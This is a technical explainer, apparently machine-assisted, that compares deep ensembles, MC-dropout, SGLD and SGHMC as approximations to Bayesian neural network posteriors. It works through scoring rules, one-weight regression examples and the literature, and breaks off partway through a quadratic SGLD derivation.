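# Ensembles, MC-dropout, SGLD and SGHMC compared for predictive uncertainty as the number of samples grows

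## Predictions averaged over many sets of network weights

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, called weights, and training sets them so that the function fits a collection of examples. Ordinary training produces one set of weights, which is used for every later prediction. A Bayesian neural network instead keeps a probability distribution over the weights and averages the predictions from many sets drawn from it. No one can draw exactly from the right distribution for networks of useful size, so researchers have proposed substitutes. Four common ones are ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout (MC-dropout), stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) and stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (SGHMC). They differ in where the draws come from and how much computation each draw takes, and so in how fast predictions improve as the number of samples, M, grows.

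### One trained network away from its data

*Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision* (Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön, 2019) uses a small example to show why a single set of weights can be a problem. The training data are 1,000 points between x = −3 and x = 3, drawn from a sine curve with added Gaussian noise whose standard deviation grows from about 0.007 to 0.14 across that interval. The network outputs a mean and a variance for each input, so each prediction is a Gaussian distribution. The trained network matched both the sine and the noise closely within the interval, but its predictions were still confident outside it, where there was no training data.

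Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that scaling an input outwards in almost every direction makes a ReLU classifier's probability for one class approach 1. ReLU units, which many networks use, pass positive numbers through unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. This makes the network piecewise linear, meaning that the input space splits into finitely many regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. An input scaled far enough enters a region that it never leaves, where the gap between the highest score and the others keeps widening. The softmax, which converts scores into probabilities by exponentiating and normalising them, then gives one class a probability approaching 1. The proof relies on the weak condition that no two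 classes have identical slopes in a region. The theorem does not apply directly to images, because their pixel values are bounded. It also does not cover every design. For example, *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra output class that absorbs the probability far from the data.

### Likelihood, prior, posterior and the average

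Write θ for a full set of weights and D for the training data, N pairs of an input x and a target y. The likelihood is the probability that the network with weights θ gives to the observed targets:

$$p(D\mid\theta)=\prod_{i=1}^{N}p(y_i\mid x_i,\theta).$$

Ordinary training looks for the θ that makes this large. The Bayesian treatment adds a prior p(θ), a distribution over weights chosen before seeing the data, often a Gaussian centred on zero. Bayes' theorem combines the two into the posterior,

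$$p(\theta\mid D)=\frac{p(D\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(D)},$$

which gives high density to weights that fit the data and are plausible under the prior. Usually a great many different settings do both. They give similar outputs near the training points and can disagree elsewhere, and the disagreement is the information that a single trained network throws away. To use it, one averages the predictions for a new input x* over the posterior. The result is the predictive distribution:

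$$p(y^*\mid x^*,D)=\int p(y^*\mid x^*,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta\;\approx\;\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}p(y^*\mid x^*,\theta^{(i)}).$$

The integral runs over thousands or millions of dimensions and has no closed form, so the right-hand side approximates it with an average over M draws. Ideally the draws come from the posterior, but in practice they come from another distribution, the sampling distribution q, which depends on the method. If q differs from the posterior, some error can remain even with infinitely many draws (the limit error). Stopping at a finite M adds a sampling error.

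In classification, the combined prediction is the average of the networks' probabilities. If three networks give a class probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.10, the average is 0.68, which is much less confident than any of the three. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, found a similar pattern in an image classifier: for some test images, the probability of the true label swung between near 1 and near 0 across successive posterior draws. The ReLU theorem still holds for each network. But if the networks favour different classes far from the data, the average probability of each class tends to the fraction of networks that favour it, which may be well below 1.

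### Noise in the data and uncertainty about the weights

An averaged prediction mixes two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is noise in the data, caused for example by a faulty sensor or an ambiguous label. It would remain even if we knew the true distribution of y given x, and more examples of the same sort do not reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing which weights are right, and it should shrink as data accumulate.

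For regression with Gaussian outputs the two can be read off a formula. The M networks predict means μᵢ and variances σᵢ², and their average is a mixture of M bell curves. Its mean and variance are

$$\hat\mu=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mu_i,\qquad \hat\sigma^2=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sigma_i^2+\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}(\mu_i-\hat\mu)^2.$$

The first term of the variance is the average noise that the networks predict. The second is their disagreement about the mean.

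If three networks predict means of 2, 3 and 7 with variances of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, the combined mean is 4. The noise term is 1 and the disagreement term is (4 + 1 + 9)/3, or about 4.67, so the total variance is about 5.67 and most of it is epistemic. At an input close to the training data, the same networks might predict means of 3.9, 4.0 and 4.1. The disagreement term then drops to about 0.007, and nearly all of the variance is noise. With M = 1, the disagreement term is zero at every input, so a single network can estimate the noise but not the epistemic uncertainty, as in the sine-curve example.

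Gustafsson and colleagues replace the mixture with a single Gaussian that has this mean and variance. This is convenient for scoring but loses the mixture's shape. In the example, the Gaussian peaks at 4, between the cluster at 2 and 3 and the outlier at 7.

The two kinds of uncertainty separate less cleanly than the formula suggests. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating them together, points out that measuring more features of each input can make some "irreducible" noise predictable. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) cites recent work that questions whether the two can be cleanly separated in high-capacity models. This matters little for comparing samplers, since the scores mostly apply to the total prediction.

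### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo as the reference

To say how far a method is from the posterior, one needs draws from the posterior, or something very close to them. The standard source is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). Neal (2011), in *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics*, describes it with the picture of a frictionless puck sliding over a hilly surface. The puck's position is the current set of weights. The height of the surface is the potential energy

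$$U(\theta)=-\log\left[p(D\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)\right],$$

so weights with high posterior density lie in the valleys. The intractable p(D) does not appear, because it would only shift the whole surface up or down. Each iteration then has three steps.

1. Give the puck a random push: draw a momentum r, with one component per weight, from a Gaussian distribution.
2. Simulate its motion for L short steps of size ε. The usual scheme, called leapfrog, updates the momentum by half a step using the slope of U, moves the weights by a full step, and updates the momentum by another half step.
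3. Compare the total energy H = U(θ) + ½ r·r at the start and at the end. Accept the new weights with probability min(1, exp(H_start − H_end)). On a rejection the chain stays where it was, and the old weights count once more in the average.

Frictionless motion conserves energy, so every proposal would pass if the simulation were exact, as *Scalable Monte Carlo for Bayesian Learning* (2024) explains. Finite steps introduce a numerical error, which the third step corrects. In one of Neal's examples, a trajectory of 25 leapfrog steps ends with the energy too high by 0.41, so its endpoint has an acceptance probability of exp(−0.41), or 0.66. The correction is exact because leapfrog motion is reversible and preserves volume. If the current weights follow the posterior, so do the next ones, at any step size. Without the fresh push, the total energy would stay nearly constant, and the puck could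 never climb above its starting energy.

The motion lets HMC travel far between draws, whereas a simpler sampler would take a random walk. But the user has to choose L and ε. With too few steps, successive draws are nearly identical, and with too many, the trajectory loops back towards its start. *The No-U-Turn Sampler* (Hoffman and Gelman, 2011) introduced NUTS, which removes the need to choose L. NUTS repeatedly doubles the length of the path, extending it forwards or backwards in time, until the path begins to turn back on itself. It then picks one of the visited points in a way that leaves the posterior unchanged. It also tunes ε automatically. The reference for the sine-curve problem is a NUTS run with 1,000 warm-up steps and 1,000 retained draws. Its predictions widen outside the interval from −3 to 3, as hoped.

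HMC serves as the reference because, if run for long enough, it is guaranteed to produce draws from the true posterior, whatever the posterior's shape. However, every leapfrog step needs a gradient over the full training set, which takes one epoch of computation. For an image classifier on the CIFAR-10 dataset, Izmailov and colleagues used 70,248 leapfrog steps per draw and three chains of 290 iterations each, or more than 60 million epochs in total. Even then, no test can confirm that the chains ran for long enough. Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that there may always be a region holding most of the posterior's mass that the chains never found. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), who argue strongly for sampling in Bayesian deep learning in *Position*, concede the same point for any realistic budget. The reference posterior is therefore a long HMC run that researchers agree to treat as the truth,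 which is a safer assumption for a network with a few dozen units than for one with hundreds of thousands of weights.

An ensemble trains M networks separately from different random starting weights. MC-dropout trains one network while randomly switching off some of its units, and keeps doing so at prediction time, so M passes give M different predictions. SGLD adds Gaussian noise to ordinary training steps, each computed on a small batch of the data, and saves weights along the way. SGHMC does the same with momentum, usually without HMC's accept-or-reject step.

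### How to score a prediction

Some scores measure the distance to the reference. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a method's prediction p to the reference prediction p_ref is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_{y}p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

for classes. For two Gaussians it becomes

$$\log\frac{\sigma_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\sigma}+\frac{\sigma^2+(\mu-\mu_{\mathrm{ref}})^2}{2\sigma_{\mathrm{ref}}^2}-\frac12.$$

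The KL divergence is zero only when the method's predictive distribution matches the reference, and its value depends on the order of the arguments. For Gaussians with equal means, if the method's standard deviation is 1 and the reference's is 2, KL(method ‖ reference) is 0.32 and KL(reference ‖ method) is 0.81.

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the method's and the reference's class probabilities, averaged over the test inputs. Agreement is the share of test inputs on which the two rank the same class first. If the reference gives two classes 0.7 and 0.3 and a method gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the total variation is 0.2 but the two agree, so agreement alone would miss much overconfidence.

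Other scores need only held-out data, examples kept back from training. The held-out log-likelihood is the average log probability (or density) that the prediction gives to the true targets:

$$\frac{1}{N^*}\sum_{n=1}^{N^*}\log p(y_n^*\mid x_n^*,D).$$

A higher score is better, and a confident mistake lowers the score a lot. When the prediction inside the logarithm is the average over M sets of weights, researchers often call the score the log pointwise predictive density (LPPD).

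Calibration error measures how far stated probabilities are from observed frequencies. For classification, the expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into bins by the probability of the top class, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. A bin with average confidence 0.90 and accuracy 0.75 has a gap of 0.15. For regression, Gustafsson and colleagues build prediction intervals at 100 confidence levels, count how often the intervals at each level cover the target, and take the area under the curve of absolute differences between coverage and confidence level (AUCE). A perfectly calibrated classifier can still be useless, for example if it always outputs the overall class frequencies.

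### Matching the posterior and predicting well

Some of these scores measure how closely a method reproduces the posterior's predictions, and others measure how good its predictions are. A method can do well on one kind of score and badly on the other.

Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?*, trace the gap to what the held-out log-likelihood estimates. Up to a constant, it estimates minus the KL divergence from the process that generated the data to the model's prediction. This quantity does not depend on the exact posterior, so an approximation can score higher than the exact posterior even when the model is correct. They fitted a linear model of the right form, whose exact posterior is available, to ten points. Some approximations that were deliberately too wide scored higher on 10,000 test points than the exact posterior did. With so little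 data, the posterior can be some way off the true parameters, and a wider distribution happens to put more mass near them. With unlimited data and a correct model, predicting well and matching the exact posterior should become the same goal, but hardly any real analysis meets both conditions.

The same thing happens with neural networks. *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2019) fitted a network to data from a cubic curve, with a gap in the middle of the data. HMC gave wide predictive intervals across the gap, as the posterior for that network and prior requires. Probabilistic backpropagation, an approximation that takes less compute, produced much the same mean with narrower uncertainty. Its 95% intervals averaged 2.01 in width, against 3.09 for HMC. Since the true curve passes smoothly through the gap, probabilistic backpropagation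 had the higher held-out log-likelihood, −0.25 against −0.42. It scored better despite approximating the posterior less well because the prior was too loose for the data.

Someone who only wants good forecasts can reasonably ignore the posterior and judge methods by held-out scores. Ensembles are a strong baseline by that measure, although Sommer and Rügamer note that they are valid approximations to the posterior only in special cases. Checking whether a method performs Bayesian inference accurately requires a reference to compare it with, and held-out scores can mislead in either direction for this purpose. Yao and colleagues suggest constructing synthetic data on which the HMC prediction is well calibrated, so that a poor held-out score suggests poor sampling rather than a poor model. This is only a partial solution, because even on such data they found the scores informative but not decisive.

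## How ensembles and MC-dropout generate samples

Ensembles and MC-dropout both get their samples from ordinary training and need very little new code. Neither has a step like HMC's accept-or-reject test to keep its samples in line with the posterior, so a separate argument is needed to connect q, the distribution each method samples from, with the posterior. Researchers still disagree about that argument for both methods.

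### Repeated training from random starts

Combining several networks is an old way to improve accuracy. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) adapted it to estimate predictive uncertainty. Most researchers now call this method a deep ensemble.

1. Choose a network that outputs a predictive distribution (class probabilities, or a mean and a variance), and a loss whose expected value is lowest when that distribution is the true one. The negative log-likelihood is such a loss.
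2. Set up M copies of the network with different random weights. The suggested default is M = 5.
3. Train each copy separately on the whole training set, visiting the data in its own random order. An optional extra is to train on slightly altered inputs too, each shifted in a direction that raises the loss, which smooths the predictions.
4. Average the M predictive distributions with equal weights.

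Many older ensembles used bagging, which trains each member on a dataset resampled from the original with replacement. On average, a resampled dataset contains only about 63% of the distinct points. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made the networks in their experiments worse, and they relied on random initialization and random data order instead. They noted that bagging is still a good source of variety for learners with a convex loss, whose training does not produce variety on its own.

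For an ensemble, q is the distribution of trained networks over all random starts and data orders, and the members are independent draws from it. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) writes the ensemble's approximate posterior as M equal point masses, one at each trained network. As M grows, the distribution formed by these point masses approaches q. No one can write down the density of q for a real network, since it depends on where the optimiser ends up from every possible start.

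### Random masks on one trained network

Dropout began as a way to prevent overfitting. It switches off units at random during training, so the network cannot rely on any one of them. Dropout is normally turned off for prediction, but Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on.

1. For each training input, draw a mask: an independent 0 or 1 for every unit outside the last layer, with probability p of a 1.
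2. Multiply each unit's output by its entry in the mask, compute the loss, and update the weights using the same mask. The loss includes weight decay, a penalty λ times the sum of the squared weights.
3. To predict, run the new input through the trained network M times, with fresh masks each time.
4. Average the M outputs. In regression, the predictive variance is the variance of the M outputs plus a constant noise variance, 1/τ.

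Switching off a unit is equivalent to zeroing its outgoing weights, so one draw from q is the trained network with some groups of weights set to zero. The passes are independent draws given the trained network, but they all share that network, and training again would give a different q. Each draw requires one forward pass, whereas each ensemble member requires a full training run.

The Bayesian reading rests on variational inference, which picks a family of simple distributions and looks for the member closest to the posterior in KL divergence. For any q,

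$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q\,\|\,p(\theta\mid D)\big)=-\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log p(D\mid\theta)\right]+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q\,\|\,p(\theta)\big)+\log p(D).$$

The last term does not depend on q, so only the other two need to be minimised. If the family consists of all networks with random masks, the ordinary dropout loss estimates the expected misfit, using one random mask per data point, and weight decay approximates the divergence from the prior. On this basis, Gal and Ghahramani describe dropout training as approximate inference in a deep Gaussian process, a layered probability distribution over functions. Matching the two objectives also requires τ = pl²/(2Nλ), where l is a length-scale that describes the prior. If the noise and the prior stay fixed, the weight decay λ has to fall as 1/N. The argument applies without modification to networks already trained with dropout.

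### Both methods in a regression with one weight

A model with a single weight shows what each q contains. Let y = θx plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, and give θ a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose the N inputs have a mean square of 1 and the least-squares slope is 1. The exact posterior is then Gaussian, with mean N/(N + 1) and variance 1/(N + 1). The predicted mean at x = 1 also has variance 1/(N + 1), which is 0.091 for 10 points, 0.0099 for 100 and 0.0010 for 1,000.

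A plain ensemble has no spread here because the squared error is a parabola in θ with a single minimum, and training from any starting point ends there. Every member has a slope of 1, whether the ensemble has five members or 5,000, so the disagreement term in the predictive variance is zero. Weight decay would move the minimum but would not create any spread.

Now apply dropout to the input, with a drop probability of 0.2 and no weight decay. Common software uses inverted scaling, which divides the surviving inputs by 0.8 so that their average stays the same. Averaged over the masks, and leaving out the noise, the loss for a fitted weight w is proportional to

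$$0.8\left(1-\frac{w}{0.8}\right)^2+0.2=1-2w+\frac{w^2}{0.8},$$

which is lowest at w = 0.8. Dropout thus shrinks a true slope of 1 to 0.8. At prediction time the scaled slope is 0.8/0.8 = 1 when the input survives and 0 when it does not. The draws have mean 0.8 and variance 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. N appears nowhere in this calculation. With five data points the exact variance is 0.167, so dropout happens to be about right. With 1,000 points its variance is 160 times too large, and its mean is still 0.8.

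The spread depends on the size of the slope. A true slope of 2 would give a variance of 0.64, and a slope of 0 would give no variance, no matter how few data points there are. In this model, dropout measures how much the prediction relies on the input, not how uncertain the slope is.

A network with one weight is a harsh test because it cannot compensate when its only input is dropped. If it receives ten copies of the input and drops each independently, training spreads the slope across them. The mean prediction at x = 1 rises to 0.976 and the variance falls to 0.024. This improvement comes from the architecture, and the variance is still the same for every N.

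### The dispute over MC-dropout

*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) proves a version of this result for networks of any architecture. Repeating every training point the same number of times leaves the average loss unchanged, so the same weights minimise it. The dropout rate was set in advance, so the distribution of predictions does not change either. A posterior would become narrower, because the copies would count as new evidence. Osband and colleagues call the lemma "somewhat contrived", and it holds the weight decay fixed, while Gal and Ghahramani's formula requires less of it as N grows. Reducing the weight decay does not help much, since the one-weight example has none and its spread still does not shrink.

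Training on data at new inputs can change the spread of MC-dropout's predictions because it changes the weights. Under squared error, the average loss over dropout masks equals the squared error of the mean prediction plus the variance across masks. Training therefore reduces the variance at the training inputs but doesn't penalize it elsewhere. This may be why MC-dropout often produces plausible-looking error bars that widen away from the data.

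Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, object to the shape of q as well as its width. They fitted a regression with ten weights, for which the exact posterior is a single Gaussian. If dropout can remove any of the weights, q consists of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 point masses, at the fitted weights and at every version of them with some entries set to zero. So q has many modes while the posterior has one, and their locations are a by-product of the method. None of the point masses was at the true weights, so q gave the true weights probability zero. The KL divergence from the exact posterior to q was infinite, compared with between 0.8 and 4.3 for the Gaussian approximations they tried.

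The infinite divergence does not by itself mean that q predicts poorly. Any finite set of points has an infinite divergence from a continuous posterior, even a million perfect posterior draws, whose averaged predictions would be excellent. The more serious problem is that a single vector of fitted weights determines the locations of all the points in q, so q cannot spread out along the directions that the data leave uncertain.

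Le Folgoc and colleagues suggest reading MC-dropout as a different Bayesian model, whose prior includes the random mask. Proper inference would then update the mask along with the weights. Data that clearly show a slope of 1 would rule out the masks that remove the slope, but MC-dropout keeps sampling masks from their prior.

The dropout rate need not stay fixed. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues judged the interpretation of dropout as sampling from an approximate posterior least plausible when the rate is not tuned on the training data, because any sensible approximation to a posterior has to depend on the data. *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) reports a grid search that gave the best accuracy at rates between 8% and 18%, from which the researchers chose 12.5%. Choosing the rate for accuracy makes q depend on the data, but it gives no particular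 reason for the spread to match the posterior's. *Distance Preserving Machine Learning for Uncertainty Aware Accelerator Capacitance Predictions* (2023) describes a more direct approach, which treats the dropout probability as a trainable parameter and fits it with a likelihood loss that balances the predicted spread against the actual errors.

Concrete Dropout, a variant that also learns the rate, comes closer to proper variational inference. Osband and colleagues accept that it improves the approximation, but point out that it has no guarantee on the remaining error. The one-weight regression shows how large that error can be. Suppose the objective is the expected misfit minus the entropy of the mask, a term that rewards randomness and comes from the divergence from the prior. Leaving out the rest of the prior term, the best drop probability is

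$$\delta=\frac{1}{1+e^{N/2}}.$$

For 10 points this is 0.0067, and the variance at x = 1 is also about 0.0067, compared with 0.091 for the exact posterior. For 20 points the variance is about 0.00005, compared with 0.048. Learning the rate thus fixes the original problem but creates the opposite one, because the spread now shrinks exponentially fast. The effect would be less extreme in a wide layer. Even so, learning the rate only finds the best member of the dropout family, and no member may be close to the posterior.

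### Perturbed and anchored ensembles

Two changes to training fix the plain ensemble's failure on the one-weight problem. Osband and colleagues proved that, with these changes, each ensemble member is an exact posterior draw in linear regression with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior.

1. Add fresh Gaussian noise, with the same variance σ² as the noise in the data, to every target.
2. Draw a set of weights θ̃ from the prior, and penalise the member's distance from θ̃ instead of its distance from zero.

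For a prior with variance λ₀ in each direction, the member then minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\tilde y_i-\theta^{\top}x_i\right)^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda_0}\,\lVert\theta-\tilde\theta\rVert^2,$$

where ỹᵢ are the noisy targets. With one weight and unit variances, the solution is (Σxᵢỹᵢ + θ̃)/(N + 1). For 10 points, the noisy targets contribute 10/121 to its variance and the prior draw contributes 1/121. The sum is 1/11, or 0.091, which is the posterior variance.

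Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues (2018) studied a simpler version, the anchored ensemble, in *Uncertainty in Neural Networks*. It keeps the original targets and randomises only each member's anchor, the point towards which that member shrinks. They proved that this too can recover a Gaussian posterior exactly, but only if the anchors come from a distribution wider than the prior. In the one-weight example with 10 points, the anchors need a variance of 11. For a neural network, no one knows how much wider the distribution should be, so the practical version draws the anchors from the prior itself. The ensemble's mean is then correct, but its variance is generally too small. The table gives the variance of the predicted mean at x = 1 for each method, with unlimited draws.

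| N | Exact posterior | Plain ensemble | MC-dropout, 20% dropped | Anchors drawn from the prior | Anchors and noisy targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.091 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.0083 | 0.091 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.000098 | 0.0099 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.0000010 | 0.0010 |

Anchored ensembles do better in models with many weights. Pearce and colleagues identified two cases in which anchors drawn from the prior give the right spread. The first is a weight that has no effect on the fit to the training data but may affect new predictions, such as the outgoing weight of a hidden unit that outputs zero on every training input. The data contain no information about this weight, so its posterior equals its prior, which the anchors reproduce. The second is a group of weights that can compensate for one another perfectly, such as two weights that affect the output only through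 their sum, when the data determine that sum. They argue that real networks partly meet both conditions. Their argument is plausible for networks with far more weights than data points, but it is not a proof, and their analysis assumes a Gaussian likelihood in weight space.

For deep networks, Osband and colleagues preferred to add randomness by giving each member a second network, called its prior function, whose random weights never change. Training adjusts the main network so that the sum of the two fits the member's noisy or resampled data. The main network learns to cancel the prior function's errors near the data, but nothing forces it to do so further away, so the members keep disagreeing there. If every target seen so far is zero, a plain ensemble may learn to predict zero everywhere and report no uncertainty. Different prior functions make this unlikely. The method is exact in the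 linear case, but for deep networks Osband and colleagues claim only that it passes this basic check.

In a plain ensemble of very wide networks, each member's random starting function plays much the same role as a prior function. *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks* (2023) treats networks wide enough to train like linear models. Each trained member is then its starting function plus a correction fitted to the data, and the random start is the only part of the training procedure that still makes members differ. But a plain ensemble has no counterpart to the noisy targets, which supplied most of the variance in the one-weight example. Bagging could provide one, and statisticians have long studied resampling as a way to generate approximate posterior draws. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) builds on that work to interpret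 the spread of an ensemble in frequentist terms, without a prior over weights.

### What random starts find

A deep network's loss has many minima, and the members of a plain ensemble usually end up in different ones. According to the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), Fort and colleagues attributed the success of ensembles to different random seeds leading to distinct modes, separated by barriers of high loss. MC-dropout and most other variational methods build their approximate posterior around one trained solution, so they miss the disagreement between solutions. Wilson and Izmailov developed this view in 2020, arguing that an ensemble approximates the Bayesian average because most of the posterior mass lies near good solutions and the members are a sample of those solutions.

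How good a sample they are depends on how often training reaches each mode. Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, worked this out for gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Let m₁, m₂, … be the local minima, and let Θᵢ be the basin of mᵢ, meaning all the starting points from which training ends there. If the starting weights come from a distribution Q₀, then after long training each member follows

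$$q=\sum_{i}Q_0(\Theta_i)\,\delta_{m_i},$$

where δ denotes a point mass. The probability of a minimum is therefore the probability of starting in its basin. Suppose that one minimum accounts for 90% of the posterior, but its basin catches only 30% of the starts. About 30% of the members will end there, and adding members only brings the share closer to 30%. The theorem assumes that the minima can be listed one by one, whereas those of real networks typically form continuous sets. Wild and colleagues point out that the dependence on Q₀ remains in that case.

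The formula also shows that q has no width around a minimum. Sommer and Rügamer criticize plain ensembles for this lack of local uncertainty and for having no principled weighting of the members. The lack of width may matter less than expected. Jordahn and colleagues added a local approximation around each member and found that, on data like the training data, large ensembles generally predicted better without it.

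A third limit is that different modes need not give different predictions. If two hidden units swap all their weights, the network moves to another point in weight space but computes the same function. Counting distinct modes therefore overstates how varied an ensemble is, since only disagreement between the members' outputs contributes to the predictive distribution.

### Formal links to Bayesian inference

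Wild and colleagues place ensembles and Bayesian methods in one framework by optimising over distributions of weights instead of single weights. The objective for a distribution Q is

$$L(Q)=\int \ell(\theta)\,dQ(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathcal{D}(Q,P),$$

where ℓ is the training loss, P a reference distribution and 𝒟 a measure of how far Q is from P. If ℓ is the negative log-likelihood, P the prior, 𝒟 the KL divergence and λ = 1, the unique minimiser is the ordinary posterior. A plain ensemble corresponds to λ = 0. Without the second term there is no reward for spreading out, and a single point mass at the best weights would minimise the objective. Wild and colleagues conclude that a plain ensemble is not Bayesian in any commonly accepted sense.

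With the KL term included, the same derivation adds random noise to each member's training, which gives a Langevin ensemble. Each member converges to a draw from the posterior if it trains for long enough. Repulsive ensembles also add a term that pushes similar members apart, so that fewer of them land in the same minimum. D'Angelo and Fortuin proposed a repulsive ensemble in 2021 that targets the ordinary posterior. Wild and colleagues derived another by adding a second divergence to the objective. They proved that it converges as the number of members and the training time both go to infinity, but the second divergence makes it converge to a distribution other than the ordinary posterior.

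These guarantees make little difference at realistic ensemble sizes. In one toy problem, Wild and colleagues used a loss with 2,000 equally deep minima and trained 20 members with each of the three methods from the same starting points. The members fell into the same minima under all three methods, and 16 of the 20 were alone in theirs. Repulsion had no effect on members without neighbours, and the added noise only moved them around within their basins. On eight real regression datasets, none of the three methods was consistently best. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) likewise concludes from the wider literature that plain ensembles do not converge to the posterior as they grow, but the versions that do converge have not outperformed them.

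Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, argue that plain ensembles are exactly Bayesian. Empirical Bayes chooses the prior that maximises p(D), the likelihood of the data averaged over the prior. If the prior can be any distribution, the best choice puts all its mass on weights that maximise the likelihood. All such weights have the same likelihood, so updating on the data leaves the prior unchanged and the posterior equals the prior. An ensemble whose members all reach the maximum likelihood is one such prior, so averaging over its members gives an exact posterior average. This is compatible with the opposite conclusion of Wild and colleagues, because they hold the prior fixed.

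The proof is correct, but it does very little to justify the ensemble's uncertainty estimates. A single trained network at the maximum satisfies the same conditions, as do five identical copies of it. In the one-weight regression, the empirical Bayes posterior is a point mass at the least-squares slope, with zero variance for every N. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues acknowledge that these priors could be considered too strong because they make inference trivial, and that their result does not identify which of the infinitely many optimal priors gives the best uncertainty. The result changes what "Bayesian" refers to, and it gives no reason to expect an ensemble to match an HMC run with a fixed Gaussian prior.

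A plain ensemble does match a posterior with a fixed prior in one setting. Rügamer (2026), in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, analyses ReLU networks with one hidden layer and a Gaussian prior. If the network has exactly as many hidden units as the true function needs, then with unlimited data the posterior shrinks to a set of equal point masses, one for each ordering of the units. The limiting distribution of an ensemble has the same form. But all these points compute the same function, so the epistemic uncertainty in the predictions has vanished by then.

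The match breaks down when the network has spare units. Two units can then replace one, with the original's incoming and outgoing weights multiplied by √c in the first copy and by √(1 − c) in the second, for any c between 0 and 1. The copies contribute fractions c and 1 − c of the original output, and the sum of squared weights is unchanged. The fit to the data and the prior density are therefore the same for every c, so the posterior spreads over a continuous surface instead of collapsing to points. All these weights give the same predictions, so the example matters more for matching the posterior over weights than for forecasting. With limited data, moving the weights in some directions around each solution does change the predictions, and a plain ensemble does not deliberately spread its samples along those directions. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*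 (2026) describes a way to add this spread by starting a sampling chain from each ensemble member and letting it explore the surrounding basin.

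## How SGLD and SGHMC generate samples

SGLD and SGHMC take samples along the path of a single training run, whereas an ensemble takes them from the end points of many runs. Both methods add noise to keep the weights moving after they reach a good solution. If the steps are tiny and the noise is the right size, the weights spend time in each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Practical runs use larger steps and mini-batch gradients, both of which change q, the distribution the samples come from.

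### Gradient descent with added noise

Welling and Teh (2011), in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, started from ordinary mini-batch training. At each step, a random batch S of n data points gives an estimate of the gradient of U, the potential energy that HMC also uses:

$$\hat g(\theta)=-\nabla\log p(\theta)-\frac{N}{n}\sum_{i\in S}\nabla\log p(y_i\mid x_i,\theta).$$

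The factor N/n scales the batch up to the size of the full dataset, so the estimate is right on average. SGLD takes a step of size α against this gradient and adds Gaussian noise to every weight:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\alpha\,\hat g(\theta)+\sqrt{2\alpha}\,\xi,\qquad \xi\sim\mathcal N(0,I).$$

Welling and Teh call the step size ε, multiply the gradient by ε/2 and add noise with variance ε, which is the same update with α = ε/2. Training code usually uses the average loss per example, U/N, so a learning rate of 0.1 with 50,000 examples corresponds to α = 0.000002. The noise added to each weight then has a standard deviation of 0.002.

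The noise must have variance 2α for this update to sample from the posterior. If many copies of the network follow the update independently, two flows change their density p in weight space. The gradient steps move copies downhill, which creates a flow of −p∇U. The noise moves copies from crowded regions to sparse ones, and with variance 2α per step this flow is −∇p. The flows cancel everywhere when ∇p = −p∇U, which gives p ∝ exp(−U), the posterior. With variance 2αT, they would cancel at p ∝ exp(−U/T) instead. Setting T = 0 gives ordinary training, and T = 2 would double the variance of a Gaussian posterior.

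The balance is exact only for infinitely small steps. SGLD omits HMC's accept-or-reject correction, which would need a pass over the full dataset.

### A quadratic example

One weight with U = λθ²/2 shows how much error a finite step causes. The posterior is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1/λ, so a larger curvature λ means a narrower posterior. With full gradients and a constant step, the update is

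$$\theta\leftarrow(1-\alpha\lambda)\,\theta+\sqrt{2\alpha}\,\xi.$$

In the long run the variance stops changing, so it must satisfy v = (1 − αλ)²v + 2α. Solving for v gives

$$v=\frac{1}{\lambda\,(1-\alpha\lambda/2)}.$$

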